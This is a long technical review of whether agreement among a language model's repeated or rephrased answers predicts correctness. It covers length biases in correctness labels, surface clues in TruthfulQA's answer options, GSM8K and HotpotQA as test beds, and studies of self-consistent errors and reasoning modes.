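| Score | AUROC with perfect labels | 30 errors spread evenly over short and long answers | All 30 errors on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
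| Score unrelated to length | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the last column, 50 of the 70 answers labelled correct are short, compared with 50 of the 130 labelled wrong. Brevity therefore appears to predict truth slightly better than the score, which actually does predict it.

Santilli and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ranking answers by length alone was competitive with established methods when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it placed last when they came from AlignScore or the judge. The positions of whole-answer probability and perplexity also changed a great deal between labelling methods. Rankings were more stable under the three labelling methods that agreed best with people.

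A detector can also learn the length bias in its training labels. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict correctness from a model's internal activity. The probes' confidence scores had a correlation of −0.7 with response length when trained on ROUGE-L labels, and zero when trained on the judge's labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* found that some methods' AUROC changed substantially for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B when labels from a GPT-4o mini judge replaced ROUGE-L labels. For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower value; the drop from the original value is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUROC over three question sets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

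Answer format explains part of the gap between the labels. When the researchers showed Mistral five examples of the expected format, the difference between semantic entropy's two AUROCs shrank from 0.07 to about 0.02. They also found that simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length could rival or beat semantic entropy. The standard deviation requires several answers to the same question, so it is a crude agreement score that ignores meaning.

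Using a judge model to label answers reduces the length problem but doesn't rule out other biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to judge answers and to score them could inflate the result, because the two uses may share errors. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could affect both a judge's labels and a model's stated confidence. In open-ended tasks, a judge may have the opposite length bias, since earlier research found that judge models favour longer responses. All this evidence concerns scores for single answers or repeated samples on one question. The derivation applies equally to consistency across questions, but these experiments don't show how large the bias would be there.

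### Do longer answers contain more false claims?

Length could also have a real connection with truth. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as a virus, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. A program split each response into small factual statements, checked them against Wikipedia, and searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support.

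Longer responses were slightly less accurate per statement. For biographies, the share of supported statements fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Longer responses also contain more statements, so they are less likely to be entirely true.

The researchers tested three explanations using the biographies:

- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** An unsupported statement made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no lasting effect. When the researchers put false details into the first sentence, the accuracy of the rest barely changed, from 90.8% to 91.2%.
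- **A long preceding text makes accuracy harder to maintain.** The researchers asked for a fixed 200-word section on a person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed the career section's accuracy only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Writing 400 words on a single topic gave lower accuracy than dividing the 400 words between two topics. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per response and 88.3% with two.

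Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of reliable facts is the main cause. This would explain the small overall decline, because a long biography must include obscure details, while a short one can keep to the best-known facts.

The checking method could account for some of the decline. It agreed with people on 89.3% of statements in a separate test, so its error rate was larger than the four-point drop in biographies. It also treats any fact it can't find online as false, so if later statements are more obscure, it may wrongly reject more of them. The experiment also used only one model, from 2024. Zhao and colleagues cite one earlier paper that found a similar decline and another that found no increase in false content in longer descriptions.

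### How difficulty, length, agreement and truth are connected

Question difficulty can affect length, agreement and truth at once. Suppose half the questions are easy, with short answers that usually agree and are true 90% of the time. The other half are hard, with long answers that often disagree and are true 40% of the time. Suppose also that length and agreement are unrelated to truth within each half. Over all the questions, agreement and brevity each have an AUROC of 0.77. They can help decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same hard question to choose.

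A model's uncertainty can also affect length directly, since an uncertain model may hedge or reason for longer. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space* that incorrect answers from reasoning models are often longer and that many uncertainty scores implicitly use this. They cite Devic and colleagues, who found that reasoning length alone was a competitive measure of confidence in models with extra training for reasoning. When uncertainty causes the extra length, length provides real information about whether an answer is true.

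Research on models that answer questions about pictures gives similar evidence. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), answer length alone could distinguish clean questions from those made uncertain by the image, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on three models. Semantic entropy reached only 0.67 to 0.77 on the same models. This test measured whether a score could detect a source of uncertainty, not whether the answers were correct. When the uncertainty came from the question's text, the best agreement-based scores still reached 0.77 to 0.81 on three models after the researchers controlled for length, so those scores reflected more than length.

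Longer answers can also be less truthful, because they can add claims the model is less sure of, and each extra claim is another point on which two answers can conflict. Even if every answer is equally true, length can change the score when the score sums log-probabilities, and it can change the label when the label is based on word overlap.

Before removing the effect of length, an analyst therefore needs to know which of these paths is responsible for it. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* suggests that this depends on the task. In translation, quality scores hardly varied with length, so most of the variation in confidence with length was probably a distortion. In maths and summarisation, quality was mildly associated with length, so some of that variation may have reflected real differences in quality.

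## What do TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HotpotQA each test?

Length and style can distort a test of agreement more on some questions than on others. TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HotpotQA are widely used sets of questions with known answers, but models fail on them for different reasons and graders mark them in different ways, so a link between agreement and correctness would mean something different on each. Their creators didn't design them to measure agreement, so a tester has to add repeated samples, paraphrases or linked questions.

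### TruthfulQA: questions that invite a shared mistake

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Most are one sentence long, and the median length is nine words. One is about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers and a source.

Lin and colleagues wrote the TruthfulQA questions to elicit false answers from models. They tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model, sampled several answers to each, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them. Because of this filtering, high agreement among GPT-3's answers to the 437 questions in a self-consistency test would mostly indicate repeated errors. The effect should be weaker for later models, which have different weaknesses.

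Many of the errors also persist when the question is reworded. GPT-3 answered that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds both when asked how long the memory is and when asked how long a goldfish remembers something. Its overall truthfulness changed little on paraphrased questions. Different models often fail on the same questions too. On more than 80% of the questions, at least two of the largest models from four families gave a false and informative answer. Inferring truth from agreement depends on wrong answers differing from one another, but wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions are often the same.

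A person grades each written TruthfulQA answer by picking one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true" or "qualified truth", without knowing which model wrote it. Each label has a fixed score, and answers scoring at least 0.5 count as true. An outside checker picked the true answer from each of 100 pairs of reference answers and disagreed with the answer key on 7 pairs.

Because human grading is slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a judge model. It matched the human verdict on 96% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers under the default prompt, but on only 80% when the prompt made the model write in the style of a blog post. The drop is partly because fewer of the blog-style answers were false. Marking every answer false would have matched 80% of the human verdicts under the default prompt and 64% under the blog prompt. But the judge was also less accurate on long answers and often misjudged qualified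 ones, so length and hedging can affect the truth labels here as well.

### Clues in TruthfulQA's answer options

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, but the options can contain clues to the correct answer. In TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues calculated the probability of each reference answer separately. Later testers often showed a model all the options at once, so it could compare them.

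Turner and Kurzeja criticised this set-up in 2025 because a program can often find the right answer without seeing the question. Suppose the options are "Coughing can stop a heart attack", "Coughing can end a heart attack" and "Coughing does nothing for a heart attack". The first two mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer, and the third stands out as the odd one. They wrote a program that used a language model to look for these two clues in the options alone. It chose the right option about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing.

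TruthfulQA's developers responded with a binary-choice version, which pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. They chose the incorrect answers by hand and tried to match the correct ones in format and length. They also argued that models had not been exploiting the old clues significantly, because scores on the two versions were very similar and nearly all models did better on the new one. They reasoned that capable models should have scored higher on the old version if its extra options had been helping. This is only moderate evidence, because random guessing gets 50% on the new version and much less on the old one. The comparison also can't detect clues that both versions share.

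Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found such a clue in the binary-choice version. They described each answer by six surface features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, the average length of its words, and how much it repeats words. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability, to predict which answers were true. On pairs left out of the fitting, it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715, even though it used neither the question nor the meaning of the answer.

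| Feature | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open with a negation | 25% | 6% |
| Average number of negations | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Number containing "no" | 195 of 790 | 49 of 790 |
| Number containing "nothing" | 61 of 790 | 0 of 790 |
| Average number of words | 9.4 | 8.6 |

Negation was the main clue. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592, whereas removing word count lowered it only to 0.709. Controlling for length alone would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

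Some of this pattern is legitimate. The questions are about misconceptions, so "no" is often the right answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. But a model could also habitually deny any claim that sounds like a myth. It would be right fairly often and give the same verdict on repeated samples, and its denials would rarely contradict each other. Agreement and truthfulness would then rise together even if the model knew little, as they can with habitual refusals.

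How the negation pattern affects a test of agreement depends on whose answers the tester compares. If a model writes its own answers, the wording of the reference answers matters only for grading. If the tester instead uses mutual predictability to label the reference answers, the labels could follow the negation pattern. Labelling an answer "true" if it opens with a negation and "false" otherwise would be right about 60% of the time.

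### Removing the clues

Namjoo and colleagues also developed a method, Audit-Prune, for removing the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. It gives each pair the score

b = Σ |β| × |Δ|,

where β is the regression's weight for a feature and Δ is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. A pair whose true answer has an extra "no" therefore gets a high score, while a pair whose false answer has the extra "no" gets nothing for that feature.

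The program works as follows:

1. It removes the pair with the highest score.
2. It fits the regression again and recalculates all the scores.
3. It repeats these steps until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
4. It puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUROC above the limit.

This left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. On the smaller set, TruthfulQA-476, 14 models ranked in much the same order as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random sets of the same size. The mix of topics changed more, as the program kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the "Misconceptions" category but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 3 of 16 on nutrition. If an agreement score did worse on TruthfulQA-476 than on the full set, the change of topics could be part of the reason.

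To see whether the clues affect programs that learn from TruthfulQA, the researchers trained a classifier on each of nine models' internal representations of the answers. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 27% of these pairs when trained on the full set and 45% when trained on TruthfulQA-476. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain. None changed significantly on another 131 pairs written without attention to style.

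The reversed pairs are somewhat artificial because a language model had to write convoluted sentences to fill false statements with negations. Its instructions included "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads" as a good example. An automated check flagged 40 of 111 pairs because the rewritten false answer might no longer make the original claim. The researchers verified every pair by hand, but awkward wording may still have caused some of the classifiers' errors.

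An AUROC near 0.5 also rules out only the clues that these six features can detect. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to choose between the two options without the question, and it chose correctly on 83% of binary-choice TruthfulQA. Some of that accuracy comes from knowledge rather than style, because anyone who knows that coughing can't stop a heart attack can reject the false option without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

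### GSM8K: one number to check

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school maths problems, of which about 1,000 are for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write the problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, 100 books cost $500, and the task is to find how many books he can buy per school. Each school's share is $9,000 and each book costs $5, so the answer is 1,800.

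A program can grade the final number in a GSM8K solution by exact match, as in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models. A judge's preference for a certain length or tone therefore can't affect the label. But the label covers only the number, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer, so a solution labelled correct may still contain false statements.

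Wrong numerical answers can differ widely. On a problem whose answer was 17, three of the solutions that Cobbe and colleagues print gave 13, 25 and 15. Wrong answers can also match. All four solutions to the problem about Bob were wrong, and two of them gave 18 because they used $500 as the price of a single book. The researchers chose these solutions partly for variety, from models of different sizes and training methods, so they don't show how often one model repeats an error.

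Length is harder to interpret. A problem with more steps usually needs a longer solution and offers more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will solve 96% of two-step problems but only 85% of eight-step ones. Its answers will also differ from each other more often on the longer problems, so the number of steps can be a confounder.

Writing out the steps can also make a model more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write a full solution, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. An analyst who adjusts for length as if it were purely a matter of style would also remove the effects of problem difficulty and useful working.

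GSM8K is now too easy to separate strong models. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues roughly projected that a model trained only on example solutions would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model. By December 2023, small models trained on synthetic problems had passed 80%, with a second model choosing among their solutions (*TinyGSM*).

When a model scores highly, an agreement measure has few errors to detect, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. After the problem writers had repaired or discarded disputed problems, 1.7% of a sample still produced disagreements. Suppose a model gets 97% on 1,000 test problems, so the key marks 30 answers wrong. If 17 of those answers (1.7% of 1,000) are really correct, only 13 true errors remain. By the formula for label errors in the previous section, an agreement score with a true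 AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.67, provided the faulty labels are unrelated to the score. A weak result from a very accurate model could therefore be due more to errors in the key than to a flaw in the agreement measure.

The problems are also poorly suited to testing consistency across questions. Cobbe and colleagues told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, and measured the similarity between problems to enforce this. The answer to one problem therefore gives almost no information about the answer to another. If seeing the solution to one problem still makes the solution to another more predictable, the cause is probably a shared method or format. Testers who want linked questions have to create them, for example by asking separately for each school's share of the money, the price of a book and the number of books per school.

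### HotpotQA: answers that depend on other answers

HotpotQA comes closer to providing linked questions. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed paid workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that needed facts from both. The dataset has about 113,000 questions. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. One paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and the other shows that he had been in Malfunkshun.

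A tester can split this question into two sub-questions: which member died, and what was his former band? The answer to the second should match the answer to the full question. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues found that 42% had this chain structure. Other questions compare two things, such as the home countries of two bands, or ask for something that meets several conditions.

HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer but doesn't include the sub-questions, so the tester has to supply them. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) trained one model to generate a simple question for each step and another to answer it. Generating sub-questions automatically saves work, but a badly worded one can make sound answers look inconsistent.

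How the tester words the second sub-question also matters. Naming Andrew Wood in it gives the model the answer to the first sub-question. If the tester instead inserts the model's own answer, a model that picked the wrong member may give that person's former band in answer to both the second sub-question and the full question. All three answers would then be consistent, but the final one would be false.

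A model can also reach the correct final answer from a false sub-answer. Asked whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC are from the same country, it may correctly say no while believing that AC/DC are from New Zealand rather than Australia. Its answers are consistent with each other even though one is false. Yang and colleagues checked manually and found that 92% of the questions in the development set, which researchers use for testing during their work, required more than one step. On the rest, a model could get the final answer right without knowing the answer to one of the sub-questions.

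Most HotpotQA answers are names, dates or other short phrases. *KGCaRe* (2026) used 500 development questions, of which 475 had answers of this kind and 25 had yes-or-no answers. Agreement by chance is much more likely on a yes-or-no question, so a tester should analyse the two groups separately.

The reference answers are short, but a model's answers may be longer. The public leaderboard uses F1 (*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, 2020), so extra words lower the score. A tester who turns these scores into correctness labels could again be measuring brevity.

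The text supplied with the question also affects whether the answers agree. In one version of HotpotQA, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. Its answers to the full question and the sub-questions may then agree because they all copy from the same paragraph. That agreement would show that the model reads consistently, but the answers would be true only if the paragraph was. Asking the same questions without the paragraphs is a better test of what the model knows.

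### What a result on each benchmark would show

| Benchmark | Grading | Main surface cue | If agreement predicts correctness | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A person or judge model for written answers; an answer key for multiple choice | Negation in the reference answers; refusals in written answers | Agreement is useful even where misconceptions are common, provided that habitual denials and refusals don't explain the link | Shared misconceptions can defeat agreement, which may still work on ordinary questions |
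| GSM8K | Exact match on the final number | Solution length, which partly reflects the number of steps | Errors scatter enough for agreement to favour the right number, though the reasoning may still be false | Agreement fails under favourable conditions, unless the model makes too few real errors for a fair test |
| HotpotQA | Word overlap (F1) with a short reference answer | Extra words in the answer; wording copied from the supplied paragraphs | Answers that fit their sub-answers are more often right, though supplied text may explain the fit | Early mistakes may carry through, or the model may find answers without using both facts |

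## Does repeated agreement on one question predict a correct answer?

Most published tests of agreement ask a model one question many times, in the same words or in paraphrases. They test an assumption behind every kind of agreement measure, that wrong answers differ from one another, although they don't compare answers to different questions.

### Fifty answers to each question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and two smaller versions, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course had collected the answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each person compared either two models or gpt-4.1-mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step,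 drawing 50 answers per question from each set-up. For each of the 5,300 sets of 50 answers, Ding calculated self-consistency and checked whether the most common answer was correct.

Self-consistency correlated positively with a correct majority answer in all twelve combinations of set-up and benchmark. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

These correlations are hard to compare with AUROCs, partly because a majority answer can only be right or wrong. If p is the share of sets with a correct majority and few scores are tied, then

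ρ ≈ √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

When p is near one half, even a perfect score has a correlation of only about 0.87. The correlation of 0.20 for gpt-4.1 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the 0.59 for gpt-4.1-mini on AIME to about 0.87. Ties would make the real AUROCs somewhat lower, and they are common on GPQA because many sets have full or nearly full agreement.

The table shows what happens on GPQA if a user trusts only answers with at least 80% agreement.

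| Set-up on GPQA | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Correct majority, all sets | Correct majority, sets with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, in the comparison with gpt-4.1 | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, reached 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA sets, and its majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. Discarding the sets with less than 80% agreement would raise the share of correct majority answers only from 48% to 52%. The same figures imply that about 83% of its correct majority answers passed the threshold, but so did about 71% of its wrong ones. For gpt-4.1-mini reasoning step by step, about 73% of correct majority answers and 39% of wrong ones passed, so passing was much stronger evidence that an answer was correct.

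Ding calls the larger model overconfident and suggests that training after the initial text-prediction stage may have concentrated its probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that many of the errors recur. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to gpt-4.1, everyone who ran the question got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples correct. Some of those questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

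Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation using the same answers, stopping once a consensus formed took 60% fewer samples and gave the same error rate.

### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, a model can repeat the letter "C" because it is biased toward the third position. To check for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct on 12, and sampled 50 answers per question with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two shuffled orders. If a model had chosen by content, the letter of its majority answer would have changed to follow the option's text to its new position.

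When the answer options were reordered, the content of the majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models also chose "D" about 15% or 16% of the time, regardless of which answer was in that position, whereas an even spread would have given 25%. Some of the agreement on GPQA therefore comes from the format of the question.

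Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. This is weaker evidence because the confidence intervals for gpt-4.1-mini overlap, and because a preference for certain letters shouldn't by itself lower average accuracy when each letter is correct equally often.

### How far the results can be trusted

The course members wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini with recorded versions, using 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but average self-consistency was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini. The larger model again had the lower correlation between agreement and correctness (0.35 against 0.41), but with only 48 questions,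 a difference that small could easily be chance.

A small test of three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average self-consistency, 0.94, but its majority answer was correct on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, so agreement can be quite informative even on four-option questions. Ding couldn't control the sampling temperature (the setting for how random the answers are) or switch off the Claude models' internal reasoning, so the Claude scores aren't directly comparable with those of the OpenAI models.

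The main study covers one family of models from 2025 and two difficult benchmarks with short answers. It doesn't include essays or other free text, where length and phrasing could have more effect on whether two answers count as the same.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define self-consistent errors strictly. They start with the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They call the error self-consistent only if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the greedy answer, and "inconsistent" otherwise.

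The number of self-consistent errors therefore depends on how many samples the tester draws. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will match in about 46% of tests, compared with about 77% if the tester draws five. A higher temperature would also usually produce more variation and so fewer self-consistent errors.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for detecting self-consistent ones.

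Much of this gap follows from the definition. If semantic entropy uses the same samples and the same judgements of meaning, every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, which is the best possible score. A correct answer can equal that score but not improve on it, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. If a share t of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is t/2 and can't exceed 0.5. We would expect a result of 0.46 if about 92% of the correct answers had zero entropy. The same limit applies to any score that only counts how often one model's samples agree.

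Tan and colleagues also found that self-consistent errors stayed about as common, or became more common, as models got larger. Larger models usually make fewer errors. If the errors that disappear are mostly inconsistent, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of those that remain, and agreement will become less useful for detecting errors.

### The same model with and without reasoning

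Large and small models differ in more than size, and models trained to reason at length usually differ from other models in their training data too. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of models whose extended reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. The experiment used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, plus four other models for comparison. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, and a program graded the final answers by exact match.

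Althoubi tested whether wrong answers tend to differ from each other by calculating the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if six of eight samples are wrong, and four of those six give the same number while the other two match no other sample, 6 of the 15 possible pairs match, so the probability is 40%. The table gives the average for each benchmark. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are maths problems without answer options, while GPQA has four options and MMLU-Pro has ten.

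| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than with it off. Even with reasoning off, they were far from evenly spread across the wrong options. If they had been, two wrong answers would match 33% of the time on GPQA, where three options are wrong, and 11% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where nine are.

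Reasoning could have this effect by solving the easier problems and leaving harder ones, where errors are more alike. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. With reasoning on, the rate was still higher in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, had only seven suitable problems, so the large jump in the table is weak evidence. The results come from two versions of one model family, and several of the differences could be chance.

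Althoubi argues that a preference for certain answer positions can't explain the increase on multiple-choice questions, because both modes use the same parameters and are given the same options. This isn't conclusive, because with reasoning on, the model writes a long text before it answers, and that text could change how much an option's position matters. Shuffling the options in both modes would test this directly. Position can't explain the increase on the maths benchmarks, which have no options.

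Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. A user is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer with reasoning on, but when the answer is wrong, the other samples are less likely to differ from it.

Althoubi found that these two effects roughly cancel, so majority voting helped models that reasoned about as much as those that didn't. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of each group's errors on average.

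However, agreement predicted correctness less well overall with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. Over the other four benchmarks together, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8B model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model. On GPQA, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 for either model, but on MMLU-Pro it fell from 0.852 to 0.723 for the 8B model and from 0.868 to 0.771 for the 32B model.

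### Is agreement better than length?

Althoubi also tested whether length alone, measured over the model's whole output including its reasoning, predicts correctness. Shorter outputs were more often correct. The table compares the two predictors' AUROCs on MATH-500.

| Model | Agreement among eight samples | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.868 |
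| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.956 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.939 | 0.865 |

Agreement did better than length in every row, by 0.05 to 0.11, but it needed eight samples instead of one. Length also did well here, and a length bias in the labels is unlikely to explain that because the answers were graded by exact match.

Length worked well on maths problems because they vary greatly in how much writing they need, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions. Across all the models, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.97 on the three maths benchmarks but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on the two multiple-choice ones. Training a model to reason didn't seem necessary, since the highest value on MATH-500, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training.

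Hard problems also produce more disagreement, so agreement and length may partly measure the same thing. Agreement's higher AUROC doesn't show how well it would separate right from wrong answers of equal length.

### Rephrased questions

A model's answer may depend on the exact wording of a question, so paraphrasing adds a source of variation that repeated sampling lacks. In an early test, Raj and colleagues found no sign that consistency across paraphrases predicts truth. They used their paraphrased TruthfulQA questions and OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022. The entailment score had correlations of −0.25 and −0.22 with their two measures of accuracy, and consistency as judged by the volunteers had a correlation of −0.10 with both.

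Picking tokens partly at random made OPT-2.7B less consistent but more accurate. When it always picked the most probable token, 37.6% of its answer pairs counted as paraphrases of each other and its accuracy was 35.2%. When it picked tokens partly at random, those figures were 14.2% and 40.0%. Agreement scores from different sampling settings therefore can't be compared directly.

These results are a poor guide to how agreement behaves in general. TruthfulQA's questions tend to elicit repeated mistakes, so a weak or negative link between agreement and correctness is unsurprising. Raj and colleagues also had no access to TruthfulQA's judge model. One of their accuracy measures counted words shared with the reference answers, which can make the accuracy labels depend on answer length.

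In the more recent *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola had language models rewrite 1,000 factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. Eleven models with 3.8 billion to 235 billion parameters answered three versions of each question in each language. The researchers measured coherence, which they define as the average embedding similarity between answers to different versions, and used a judge model to label the answers.

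More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.644 in English and 0.393 across all six languages. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 11 models. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.1 to 0.9 for English and −0.3 to 0.8 for the six languages combined.

The correlations also compare models rather than answers. They suggest that a more consistent model may be a better one, but they don't show that a model's stable answers are right more often than its unstable ones. A model might be more accurate and more consistent than another, yet be just as consistent on the questions it gets wrong as on those it gets right. A user deciding whether to trust one answer needs a comparison of answers from the same model, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam made when they varied irrelevant context.

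The prompt required answers of 1 to 10 words and banned hedging and the reply "Unknown", so long answers and repeated refusals can't explain much of the result. Wording still seems to have mattered. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was more accurate than the 80-billion-parameter version (41.3% against 35.1%) but less coherent (46.1 against 49.1). Campese and Lauriola suggest that the larger model expressed its answers in more varied ways. If so, differences in phrasing lowered the embedding score even when the answers agreed.

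### A clinical study that measures something else

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, asking each question ten times. It found a rank correlation of −0.466 between the consistency of the answers and a "Causal Faithfulness Score", which can look like evidence that consistency predicts error.

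The score measures whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. A model answers a question and names five clinical concepts as the reasons for its answer. The researchers then remove one concept at a time from the question and ask again. The score is the share of concepts whose removal changes the answer. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the negative correlation can't show that consistent answers are less often true.

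Part of the correlation probably comes from how the score works. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, whatever concepts the question contains. Two runs will differ 48% of the time. If the researchers ask once after removing each concept, about 48% of the concepts will appear to matter, although none does. A model that always gives the same answer would score zero. Random variation alone can therefore make less consistent answers look more faithful.

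An answer may also score low even when the model used the evidence. If a patient has three symptoms that each point to the same disease, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can affect the score. Correct answers averaged 0.21 and incorrect ones 0.40, as one would expect if correct answers often have plenty of support.

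The paper's accuracy figures show the opposite pattern from its headline correlation. MedGemma had the most consistent answers (0.96) and the highest accuracy (87%), while OpenBioLLM had the least consistent answers (0.73) and the lowest accuracy (55%). Six models are too few to establish a general link, but these figures give no reason to think consistency made answers worse.

### When repeated agreement is informative

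Agreement can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it varies from question to question. An 80% threshold was of little use for gpt-4.1 on GPQA because most of its answers passed, including most of the wrong ones. A tester can spot this problem by plotting the agreement scores, without knowing which answers are right. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature may spread the scores out, but neither will help if the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time.

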